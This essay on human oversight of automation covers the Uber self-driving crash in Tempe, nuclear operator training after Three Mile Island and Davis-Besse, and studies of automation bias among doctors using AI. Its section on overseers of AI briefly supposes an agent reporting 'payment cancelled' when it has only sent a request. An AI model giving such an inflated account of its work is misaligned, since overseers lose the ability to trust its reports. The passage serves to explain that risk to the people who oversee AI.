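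A second person might not have spotted Herzberg in time. The colleague also had a screen to watch, and in Skitka's experiment pairs did no better than people working alone. But a colleague could hardly have missed a driver spending a third of the trip looking at a phone, and a word about it early in the shift might have been enough. Caplinger and another operator who lost his job over a photograph both told Wired that they would not have taken the pictures with someone beside them. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their claim is easy to believe. The calling-out also gave the driver a reason to keep looking at the road, which an instruction to stay alert does not.

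### Supervisors and managers

Uber had 16 supervisors in Tempe for 254 operators. Every car had a camera pointing at the driver's seat, so a supervisor could watch any operator's shift afterwards. Watching these videos could have revealed a habit of inattention and led to retraining or dismissal before the crash on 18 March, although it could not have stopped the car that day. If Vasquez's earlier shifts resembled her last one, a few minutes of video would have been enough to show the problem.

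Vasquez's supervisor did not tell investigators of any occasion when he had reviewed video of her. Uber said spot checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct, and it kept records only when a check found something. Managers relied on operators to report one another, which became much harder once each operator worked alone. One supervisor told Wired that the company had not wanted operators to feel spied on. Supervisors were also busy because the programme was trying to accumulate miles quickly. Vasquez had a clean record and had received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which could all be judged without knowing where she looked while the car was moving.

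No one in management was responsible for considering these weaknesses together. The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also filled that role. Uber rarely enforced some of its safety policies. For example, it required drug tests before employment and after a crash, but Vasquez had taken neither, although a supervisor reached the scene shortly after the collision.

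The managers had enough information to act. They knew that operators were using phones. Operators regularly encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for it, but its software could not predict jaywalking. Five days before the crash, according to Wired, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain that cars were being damaged nearly every other day. He urged the company to put a second operator back in each car and to shrink the fleet.

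Uber had a reason for each decision. Switching off Volvo's automatic braking avoided radar interference, delaying emergency braking avoided false alarms, and the tablet made a second operator seem unnecessary. But all three decisions relied on the remaining operator being attentive, so her lapse made them all unsafe at once. Rasmussen found a similar pattern in the Zeebrugge disaster. A safety manager with authority over both engineering and operations could have noticed this shared dependence by reviewing the plans, before anyone was hurt.

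### The state

Arizona could have demanded a testing plan, asked how Uber kept its operators attentive, or suspended the tests. It suspended them eight days after Herzberg died. Until then it had little information to act on, because it had asked for almost none. A 2015 executive order let companies test on public roads without applying for permission, provided that someone could direct the vehicle if necessary.

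This was a policy choice. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to obtain a testing permit. Wired reports that Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, publicly invited Uber to his state within hours, and the cars were on trucks the next day. Federal regulators invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor evaluated them.

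A second Arizona order, signed less than three weeks before the crash, required companies to confirm in writing that their cars met a few basic conditions, but only for cars with nobody inside. The state was treating the presence of an operator as the safeguard, without asking what that operator could be expected to do.

### The board's findings and Uber's repairs

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, and had neither adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency nor developed effective countermeasures. It also found Uber's oversight of its operators ineffective, since the company had the means to check on them but rarely did, and removing the second operator made this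 problem worse. The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine.

Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice-chairman, added a statement applying the word "complacency" to the company too. He thought Uber had dropped the observer partly because the tests were going so well. A record without incidents can lead managers to stop checking the operators, just as it can lead operators to stop checking the car.

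The website Visual Expert, in a long critique of the investigations, argues that the board contradicted itself by stressing how badly people supervise automation and then naming a person's failure to supervise it as the probable cause. The two findings are compatible, because a failure can be both predictable and the immediate cause of a death. But it is harder to defend ranking the operator's failure above Uber's decision to depend on one operator. If Uber could have foreseen that some operator would eventually stop watching, that decision explains the crash at least as well as what she did that evening.

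Uber halted road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had changed several things by then:

- **Crewing.** Two people rode in each car again. The one in the driver's seat only monitored and took over, while the other made notes and acted as a second observer. Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four per shift, with a break after two.
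- **Training.** New recruits had at least three weeks of training, including 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before they operated a test car. The course covered distraction, fatigue, emergency manoeuvres, the limits of the software and communication between the two crew members. They had to pass written and driving tests, and to recertify every year.
- **Supervision.** A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.
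- **Management.** Uber set up a safety department separate from the development team and hired people with long experience in safety management to run it. Any employee could now ask for a halt to testing.

Uber's engineers also changed the radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which suggests that they could have solved the incompatibility earlier. They removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

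The NTSB was reasonably cautious in saying only that the new supervision "begins to address" the failings, because a short loop at 25 mph is an easy test. The chime is the change that most directly addresses the problem found in the laboratory, since it gives operators immediate feedback on a lapse that would otherwise have no visible effect. But it detects only where operators are looking, so the students in Berlin who opened the right readings without taking them in would probably not have set it off.

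### Who took the blame

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Fortune, 2019). The criminal case took longer. The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The Yavapai County Attorney replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

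Maricopa prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and nobody else faced charges. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates objected that the charge singled out the driver and spared her employer. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

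*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash and names this kind of outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone," the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish writes more about public perceptions of responsibility than about legal liability.

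Her older examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because their instruments misled them about the cooling water, and early headlines blamed human error. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians could not have known about the software fault, and investigators had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents. The Tempe crash, by contrast, received immediate publicity, and a video showed the operator looking down. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges.

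The counterargument is that operators have duties and Vasquez neglected hers. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court, according to LAist. Vasquez could brake or steer at any moment, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Elish also accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society as people can.

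Vasquez's responsibility depends largely on what counts as control. She controlled the brake pedal, but not the crewing, the disabled safety systems or the delay that left her without a warning. Most people cannot choose to stay alert for hours simply because their job requires it, though that is a better excuse for an ordinary lapse than for streaming a programme. Her breach of duty justifies holding her responsible, but it does not clear the managers who had duties of their own. Punishing only the operator also leaves the next one working under the same conditions.

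### Remote staff at Waymo

Some robotaxi companies have since moved the human overseer out of the car. *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable* (Brown, 2026) describes how this works at Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, such as a construction zone with unclear signs, it can request help from a remote specialist. The specialist sees live sensor feeds and gives general guidance, such as to proceed slowly in the right-hand lane, while the car keeps steering and braking itself.

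This spares the specialist the long, uneventful monitoring that Vasquez had to do, because the specialist is called only when there is a question to answer. But the software must detect when it needs help. Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, treated her as a new object each time, and never alerted anyone to the changes. A remote specialist would not have received a request from that car in time to act.

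Brown says Waymo has a better safety record than its competitors because of its approach to oversight, but better driving software could also explain the record. She also doesn't say how Waymo trains its specialists, how many cars each one handles, or who reviews their decisions. Those details matter as much as the design, since Uber had also trained its operators and put a camera in every car.

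## How nuclear reactor operators are trained, licensed and supervised

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian reactors in the United States, licenses each nuclear power reactor operator, approves the examinations and retraining, and stations inspectors at the plants. Uber, by contrast, designed its own training course and decided who was fit to supervise a test car. Reactor operators were already licensed in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was losing water and operators with good examination results turned down its emergency cooling. Much of the present system is a response to that accident.

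### What the operators saw at Three Mile Island

The reactor was a type that keeps its cooling water under high pressure so that it does not boil. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole cooling circuit held. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens.

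Early on 28 March 1979, an equipment failure raised the pressure in a reactor at Three Mile Island. The relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators had relied on a control room light that showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. They took it to mean that the valve was closed, and water escaped for more than two hours.

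Emergency pumps started automatically and sent in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Falling pressure was letting water elsewhere in the circuit boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer towards the open valve. The rising level in the pressurizer seemed to mean that the circuit held too much water. No instrument showed the water level around the fuel. The operators cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the fuel was out of the water for long periods, and the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The commission concluded that the fuel would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

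Their training had prepared them to make this mistake. A pressurizer that fills completely, or "goes solid," loses its steam cushion, and the pressure can then jump and damage the pipes. Devanney, in *A Little Background*, writes that instructors in the 1970s drilled operators never to let this happen, and that the simulator stopped if a trainee did. The simulator belonged to the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. According to the President's Commission, it could not show the water level rising while the pressure fell, as happened in the accident, and its exercises left out accidents with several failures at once.

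The examinations did not reveal the problem because they tested whether candidates had learned the course, and the course was wrong on the crucial point. Candidates from Three Mile Island scored above the national average on the NRC's tests, and the training programme met the NRC's standard. A candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on the average mark. The instructors had no more formal education than their students, and the manufacturer's instructors had little contact with its reactor designers.

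Several people had seen the danger. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open on a similar reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. No serious harm followed, because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another power company, raised similar concerns. These concerns reached people with more authority, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed the warning on to the utilities, so it never reached the control rooms.

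### Did they need better understanding or better procedures?

Some of the evidence points to poor procedures as the problem, although people usually draw the lesson that an overseer also needs a correct mental model of the system. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* argues that the operators cut the flow when they saw those readings because of their training and poor procedural guidance. On that view, they correctly followed the instructions they had, and better instructions would have saved the reactor.

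The industry partly accepted this. After the accident, it rewrote its emergency procedures around symptoms, such as how close the water is to boiling, so that a crew can protect the fuel before it knows what has broken. An operator who follows such a procedure needs less insight than the 1979 crew did. But whoever writes the procedure needs a correct model of the plant, and the operators still have to notice when the procedure does not fit their situation.

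The crew at Three Mile Island had clues that the light might be wrong. The pipe below the relief valve was unusually hot, but they put this down to an earlier, smaller leak. They would have found that explanation less convincing if they had better understood how the pressurizer behaves. Even then, a very bad control room would have hampered them. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that listed the alarms ran more than an hour behind events. Supervisors and engineers who took charge later also had trouble working out what was happening.

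The operators in the accident needed to know what each indicator actually measured and which combinations of readings the plant could produce. One exercise in which the level rose while the pressure fell would have helped them more than general theory.

### Licences, examinations and simulators

The current licensing rules date from 1987 and have since been amended. eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, the government's online text, gives the rules as of July 2026. Anyone who moves a control that directly affects the reactor's power needs an operator's licence, and anyone who directs those people needs a senior operator's licence. Trainees may use the controls only with a licensed person beside them. Each licence covers a single facility, or a named set of units, and expires after six years or when the holder leaves the company.

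A candidate must first carry out at least five significant control manipulations, on the reactor or on a simulator of it. The written examination then samples from 14 subjects, including the physics of fission, heat transfer, the instruments, and the ways control and safety systems can fail. The senior operator examination adds seven more, including how to assess the state of the plant and choose the right procedure. In the operating test, candidates walk through the plant and use a simulator, where they have to interpret readings, handle abnormal conditions and work as part of a crew. The company may write the examinations, but the NRC has to approve them.

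The simulator must match the candidate's own plant, including its control room layout and procedures. If candidates perform their five manipulations on it, it must also model the fuel most recently loaded into the reactor. Throughout the simulator's life, the company must test it against the plant's actual or predicted behaviour and correct any discrepancies. The company must also let the NRC see the results of any failed test it has not yet resolved. These requirements address the fault in the Babcock & Wilcox simulator, from which trainees had learned something untrue about the reactor.

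Licensed operators then retrain in continuous cycles of no more than two years. They take a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. The standard programme lists 27 events and manoeuvres to practise, 12 annually and the rest every two years. The annual ones include large and small leaks of cooling water and the loss of electrical power. The two-year ones include a faulty automatic control system and a failed nuclear instrument. A company can instead design its own programme if it starts from a systematic analysis of the job and revises the training according to how people perform at work. The Berlin experiments with the space-capsule simulation give some support for practising failures, at least for the kinds of failure that the exercises cover.

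Operators must also stay in practice by working at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before taking charge of the controls again. This rule only partly meets Bainbridge's request for regular hands-on control, because a shift on a steadily running reactor may involve little except watching. Operators have to get the rest of their hands-on practice in the simulator.

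Training, licensing and supervision don't guarantee that operators pay attention. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that licensed operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

It is hard to say how much the licensing system has contributed to safety. No American power reactor has suffered a core meltdown since 1979, but the industry also changed its equipment, procedures, control rooms and training over that period, and nobody has run a controlled comparison of plants with and without examined operators.

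### Crews and the power to act

The NRC also sets a minimum crew. *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* traces this rule to a 1983 decision that followed Three Mile Island. A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on shift. One of the senior operators must always be in the control room, and a licensed person must always be at the controls. A nuclear company would have to persuade the NRC to change its requirements before it could run with a smaller crew, whereas Uber's management could decide on its own to remove the second person from its test cars.

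If the reactor's safety is in doubt, plant procedures allow the operator at the controls to shut it down without asking anyone. A separate rule lets the company depart from a licence condition in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and the company can see no permitted action that would protect the public as well. At least a senior operator must approve the departure, so someone on site can make the decision even at night. *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, an NRC notice, explains that this is the minimum rank and that a more senior manager may also give approval.

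Newer rules loosen some of these requirements. Part 53, the new regulations for advanced reactors, keeps the emergency power and extends it to a new class of "generally licensed" operators (eCFR). The NRC created this class for designs that can stay safe without human action. It is also revising the older licensing rules, according to *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026).

### The layers above the control room

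Above the operators are several layers that see different things and have very different powers.

| Layer | What it sees | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Operator at the controls | Live instruments and alarms | Can move the controls and shut the reactor down |
| Senior operator | The whole control room and the crew's work | Directs the operators and can approve an emergency departure from the licence |
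| Plant management | Inspection results, repair backlogs, costs and schedules | Can shut the plant down, and pays for repairs or postpones them |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The plant during periodic visits, and reports of events across the industry | Nothing directly, but it grades the plant and reports to the company's leadership |
| NRC resident inspectors | The plant, its staff and its records, every working day | Little directly, but the NRC can act on their reports with fines or a shutdown order |

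The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its visiting teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know where to look and can recognise a weak answer. The institute keeps its plant grades confidential, which encourages candour but prevents outsiders from checking whether they are accurate. Companies take the grades seriously partly because the industry's insurer uses them when setting premiums.

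The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, also advises the NRC on reactor hazards. In November 2026, the NRC announced that it would concentrate the committee's reviews on new technologies and issues important to safety, to meet the licensing deadlines in a 2025 executive order. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman supporting the change. The reform may be sensible because experts' time is limited, and the committee can still take up emerging safety issues. But established technologies can be dangerous too. The Tennessee Valley Authority engineer's analysis, which reached this committee before Three Mile Island, concerned a reactor type already in commercial use.

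### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the plant that had given the early warning in 1977, shut down for refuelling on 16 February 2002. Workers were due to inspect the nozzles, the metal tubes through which the control rods enter the lid of the reactor vessel. On 5 March, while repairing cracks in one nozzle, they found a cavity in the lid. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* gives the cavity's area as roughly 20 to 30 square inches. The cavity went through all 6.63 inches of the carbon steel, down to a thin stainless steel liner. Only the liner, which its designers had not meant to carry the load, was holding in the cooling water. If it had burst, the leak would have been much larger than the one at Three Mile Island.

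The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction. The water had leaked through a crack in the nozzle, and the acid had eaten away the steel over several years. Even with their examinations and simulator training, the operators in the control room had little chance of detecting the damage, because none of their instruments measured the thickness of the lid and the leak was too small to exceed the limit in the plant's licence.

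Other people had better evidence. Rust and boric acid clogged filters inside the reactor building, so staff had to replace the filters far more often than usual. During the refuelling shutdown in 2000, workers saw rust-coloured deposits on the lid. Plant staff showed an NRC resident inspector a photograph of the deposits. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, reproduces it. The photograph did not lead anyone to insist on cleaning the lid completely and examining the metal.

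The different layers of oversight all assumed that somebody would notice a leaking nozzle before corrosion did serious damage. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that the industry judged such damage unlikely for this reason in 1993, and the NRC agreed. The assumption failed at Davis-Besse because joints above the lid had leaked for years and left deposits, which gave workers a harmless explanation for any new ones. The deposits also hid the metal, and managers had repeatedly postponed a plan to enlarge the small openings for inspecting it.

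The layers also shared a source of information, because the NRC and the peer reviewers both depended heavily on the company's unreliable account of its inspections. In 2006 the company accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid and the quality of the inspections. Rasmussen's point about measuring channels applies here, because an extra reviewer who read the same reports would have added very little.

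The NRC came close to finding the cavity sooner. After another plant found dangerous nozzle cracks in 2001, the NRC asked vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, then accepted a compromise date in February. GAO found that the risk estimate behind this decision was flawed, and that the NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. A clean record had again led to less checking, this time by the regulator.

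*Degradation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Reactor Pressure Vessel Head* (Howell, 2002) reports the findings of a task force that the NRC set up to examine its own conduct. The task force blamed the plant for neglecting safety problems, the NRC for failing to put together information it already had, and the whole industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks. Senior managers endorsed all but two of its 51 recommendations, as NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records. The plant stayed shut for two years.

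NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) also covers the 2010 discovery of cracks in the nozzles of the replacement lid. This time inspectors found the problem before the acid had done serious damage. This is encouraging evidence that the layers of oversight can catch nozzle cracks, but weaker evidence that they would catch a slow problem of a kind nobody had seen before.

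### What carries over to people who oversee AI

Nuclear reactors and AI both put a few people in charge of an automated system in which they seldom have to intervene. Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they rarely use applies to both, but the remedies used at reactors are harder to transfer to AI.

A reactor changes slowly. Its owner cannot alter it much without telling the regulator, and an operator can spend a career in one control room. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new version can fail in different situations from the old one, so a six-year licence to oversee a particular model would last several times longer than the model. Reactor operators can also use physics to reason about parts of the plant that no instrument shows, but no theory predicts as reliably what a large AI model will do with an unfamiliar request.

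It is similarly hard to list the failures that overseers of AI should practise. Reactor operators have a manageable syllabus of leaks, power cuts and stuck rods, whereas a general-purpose AI system does many kinds of work and can get each of them wrong in many ways. But the nuclear syllabus has also had gaps. In 1979 it did not cover a stuck valve with a rising water level, although this had already happened elsewhere. The nuclear industry knows its failure modes partly because plants must report incidents, and examiners use those reports to write questions. AI developers could also collect and share failures, but they would have to do it quickly enough for the lessons to still apply to the models in use.

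Simulation may be easier for training AI overseers than for training reactor operators. A nuclear company has to build an expensive imitation of its plant and keep proving that it is accurate. An organisation that uses an AI system can often run the system itself on copied data, cut off from the outside world. Trainers can replay an old failure or plant an error to see whether the overseer finds it, then repeat the exercise when a new version arrives. The exercise is useful only if the system behaves as it does in real work, and the NRC requires the same fidelity of nuclear simulators.

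An AI agent's report can also mislead in the way the indicator light did. An agent that reports "payment cancelled" may only have sent the cancellation request, and an overseer who knows this will check the bank's record. Overseers can learn this without understanding how the model works, and the knowledge remains useful when the model changes. They can also learn what data a system receives, which tools it can use, which of its reports have independent confirmation, and what happens to unfinished work if they stop it. The last point matters because stopping a system does not always prevent harm. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down almost at once, but its fuel kept producing heat, which caused the damage.

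The comparison also arguably sets the wrong standard. Two licensed pairs per shift, a full-scale simulator and yearly tests make sense for a machine that could force a region to evacuate, but they would be excessive for software that drafts letters. Most organisations could not afford them, and an expensive licence might drive users towards AI systems that nobody oversees. The nuclear industry requires less of operators where a reactor's design leaves less for them to do.

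That argument counts against copying all the rules, but there are many options between a reactor licence and almost no requirements. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training, but doesn't prescribe an examination. For systems that can do serious harm, an organisation could go further at moderate cost by testing overseers on the system they will supervise, retesting them after a major update, and withdrawing them from duty if they are out of practice.

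The Davis-Besse case suggests that some of that effort should also go to the people above the operators. The NRC licenses the people who move the controls and the people who direct them. The managers who postponed better access to the reactor lid and the officials who accepted the later inspection date did not have to pass a licensing exam to make those decisions. In an organisation that uses AI, the equivalent decisions include when to install an update and how many systems one person should watch, and operators usually don't make them.

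## Doctors who read scans and cases with AI

Doctors, like reactor operators, train for years and pass examinations before they may work alone. They are easier to study because they make many separate judgements a day, and a biopsy, an operation or the later course of the illness often shows which were right. Researchers can compare doctors' answers with and without AI and count how often the AI changes an answer for better or worse. These counts give fairly direct evidence on whether professional skill, or a course about AI, protects people from the AI's mistakes.

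### When the AI is wrong

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

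In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no cited source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Most of these physicians rejected unsupported answers almost every time, so they were not deferring blindly. They went wrong when their check seemed to confirm the AI's mistake. However, the groups are small and depend on the physicians' own ratings. The influence could partly run in the other direction, since a physician already half persuaded by an answer may read its sources more generously.

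An AI can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast-screening programme as they read 60 mammogram examinations with and without AI marks. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of these cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

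*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that on cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that fixation rates, which record where the eyes come to rest, also fell. Some of these readers probably looked less closely rather than misjudging what they saw.

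The AI was wrong in nearly half of those cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial with a more realistic system, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 12 readings and corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477. The total harm was small, although pathologists still abandoned a correct diagnosis in one in ten of the readings where the AI was wrong.

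*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. The bias was no more frequent under time pressure, but its effect on performance seemed to be more severe. The experiment produced few cases of automation bias, so it could easily have missed a change in frequency.

### Does training or experience protect doctors?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

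Physicians with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points over all six cases. Only three cases contained errors, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the difference on the faulty cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, although nobody had told them to.

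The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to prevent the problem. It cannot show that the training was useless, because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group for comparison, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

An older experiment, reported by researchers in Beijing in 2023, separates seniority from practice at a particular task. Forty clinicians looked for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, a common sports injury, on 200 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the knee. Each clinician read the scans twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without. The researchers chose at random who started with the AI.

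| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Scans per clinician on which the AI misled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 sports-medicine specialists | 96.5% | 98.2% | 1.6 |
| 16 sports-medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 3.1 |
| 15 other orthopaedic doctors | 79.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |

The specialists and the other orthopaedic doctors all had five to ten years of experience, but the specialists knew this injury far better, and the AI misled them only about a third as often. Even the trainees did better than the orthopaedic doctors from outside the specialty. Practice at the specific judgement seems to protect people more than years in the profession do. The doctors who were most easily misled also gained the most, going from about 42 mistakes each to 9.

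Clinicians made 290 mistakes in their 8,000 readings with the AI. The researchers attributed 132 of these (45.5%) to automation bias, because the clinician had been right alone but wrong after seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis. The same clinicians made about 1,020 mistakes without the AI, so the percentage is high partly because the AI prevented so many other mistakes.

The percentage is probably also an overestimate. On scans where the AI was wrong, about 60 readings changed in the opposite direction, from wrong to right, which the AI's advice cannot explain. Clinicians evidently changed some answers between sessions for other reasons, which may account for part of the 132. Still, they were poor judges of their own susceptibility. All 20 clinicians whom the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

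Experience protected doctors less in a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

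The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figure fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for the moderately experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the very experienced. Experience helped, but even the best group got most of the scans with wrong suggestions wrong. The radiologists may have done so much worse than the knee specialists partly because a suggestion can more easily influence a grade on a scale than a judgment about whether a ligament is torn. The percentages are a poor guide to how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in hospitals, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong and no patient was at risk.

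### Does skill fade when the AI is switched off?

Expertise protects doctors only if they keep it, and the best-known evidence that AI erodes it comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four endoscopy centres in Poland. The doctors used software that marks possible polyps on the live video during a colonoscopy. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancerous.

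The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, when they were using the software for other patients, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%.

This before-and-after study had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes between the two periods, such as healthier patients or a different season or workload, could have caused the fall. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for several factors, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have searched less hard in examinations without the software rather than lost any ability.

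A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
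|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using the AI. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The experienced doctors' result is precise enough that a lasting fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, at least on this measure.

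The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and end once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a hospital that uses AI every day and wants its doctors to cope when it fails.

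Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors, who gained nothing from the AI, never relied on it enough to lose any skill. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which accounted for much of the difference AI made in an earlier randomised trial. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after doctors began using it, but what the doctors learned over those years could have hidden a loss. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore a plausible risk, supported by one worrying result but not confirmed by two others.

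### How Swedish breast screening divided the work

Screening is well suited to AI because it is repetitive work that strains human attention. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed two readers.

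*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the procedure, in which the software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The radiologists could also see the software's findings while they read. The researchers randomly assigned women to this arrangement or to standard double reading, and reported the results in stages, the last in 2026. Sánchez gives the figures for the 105,934 women in the trial.

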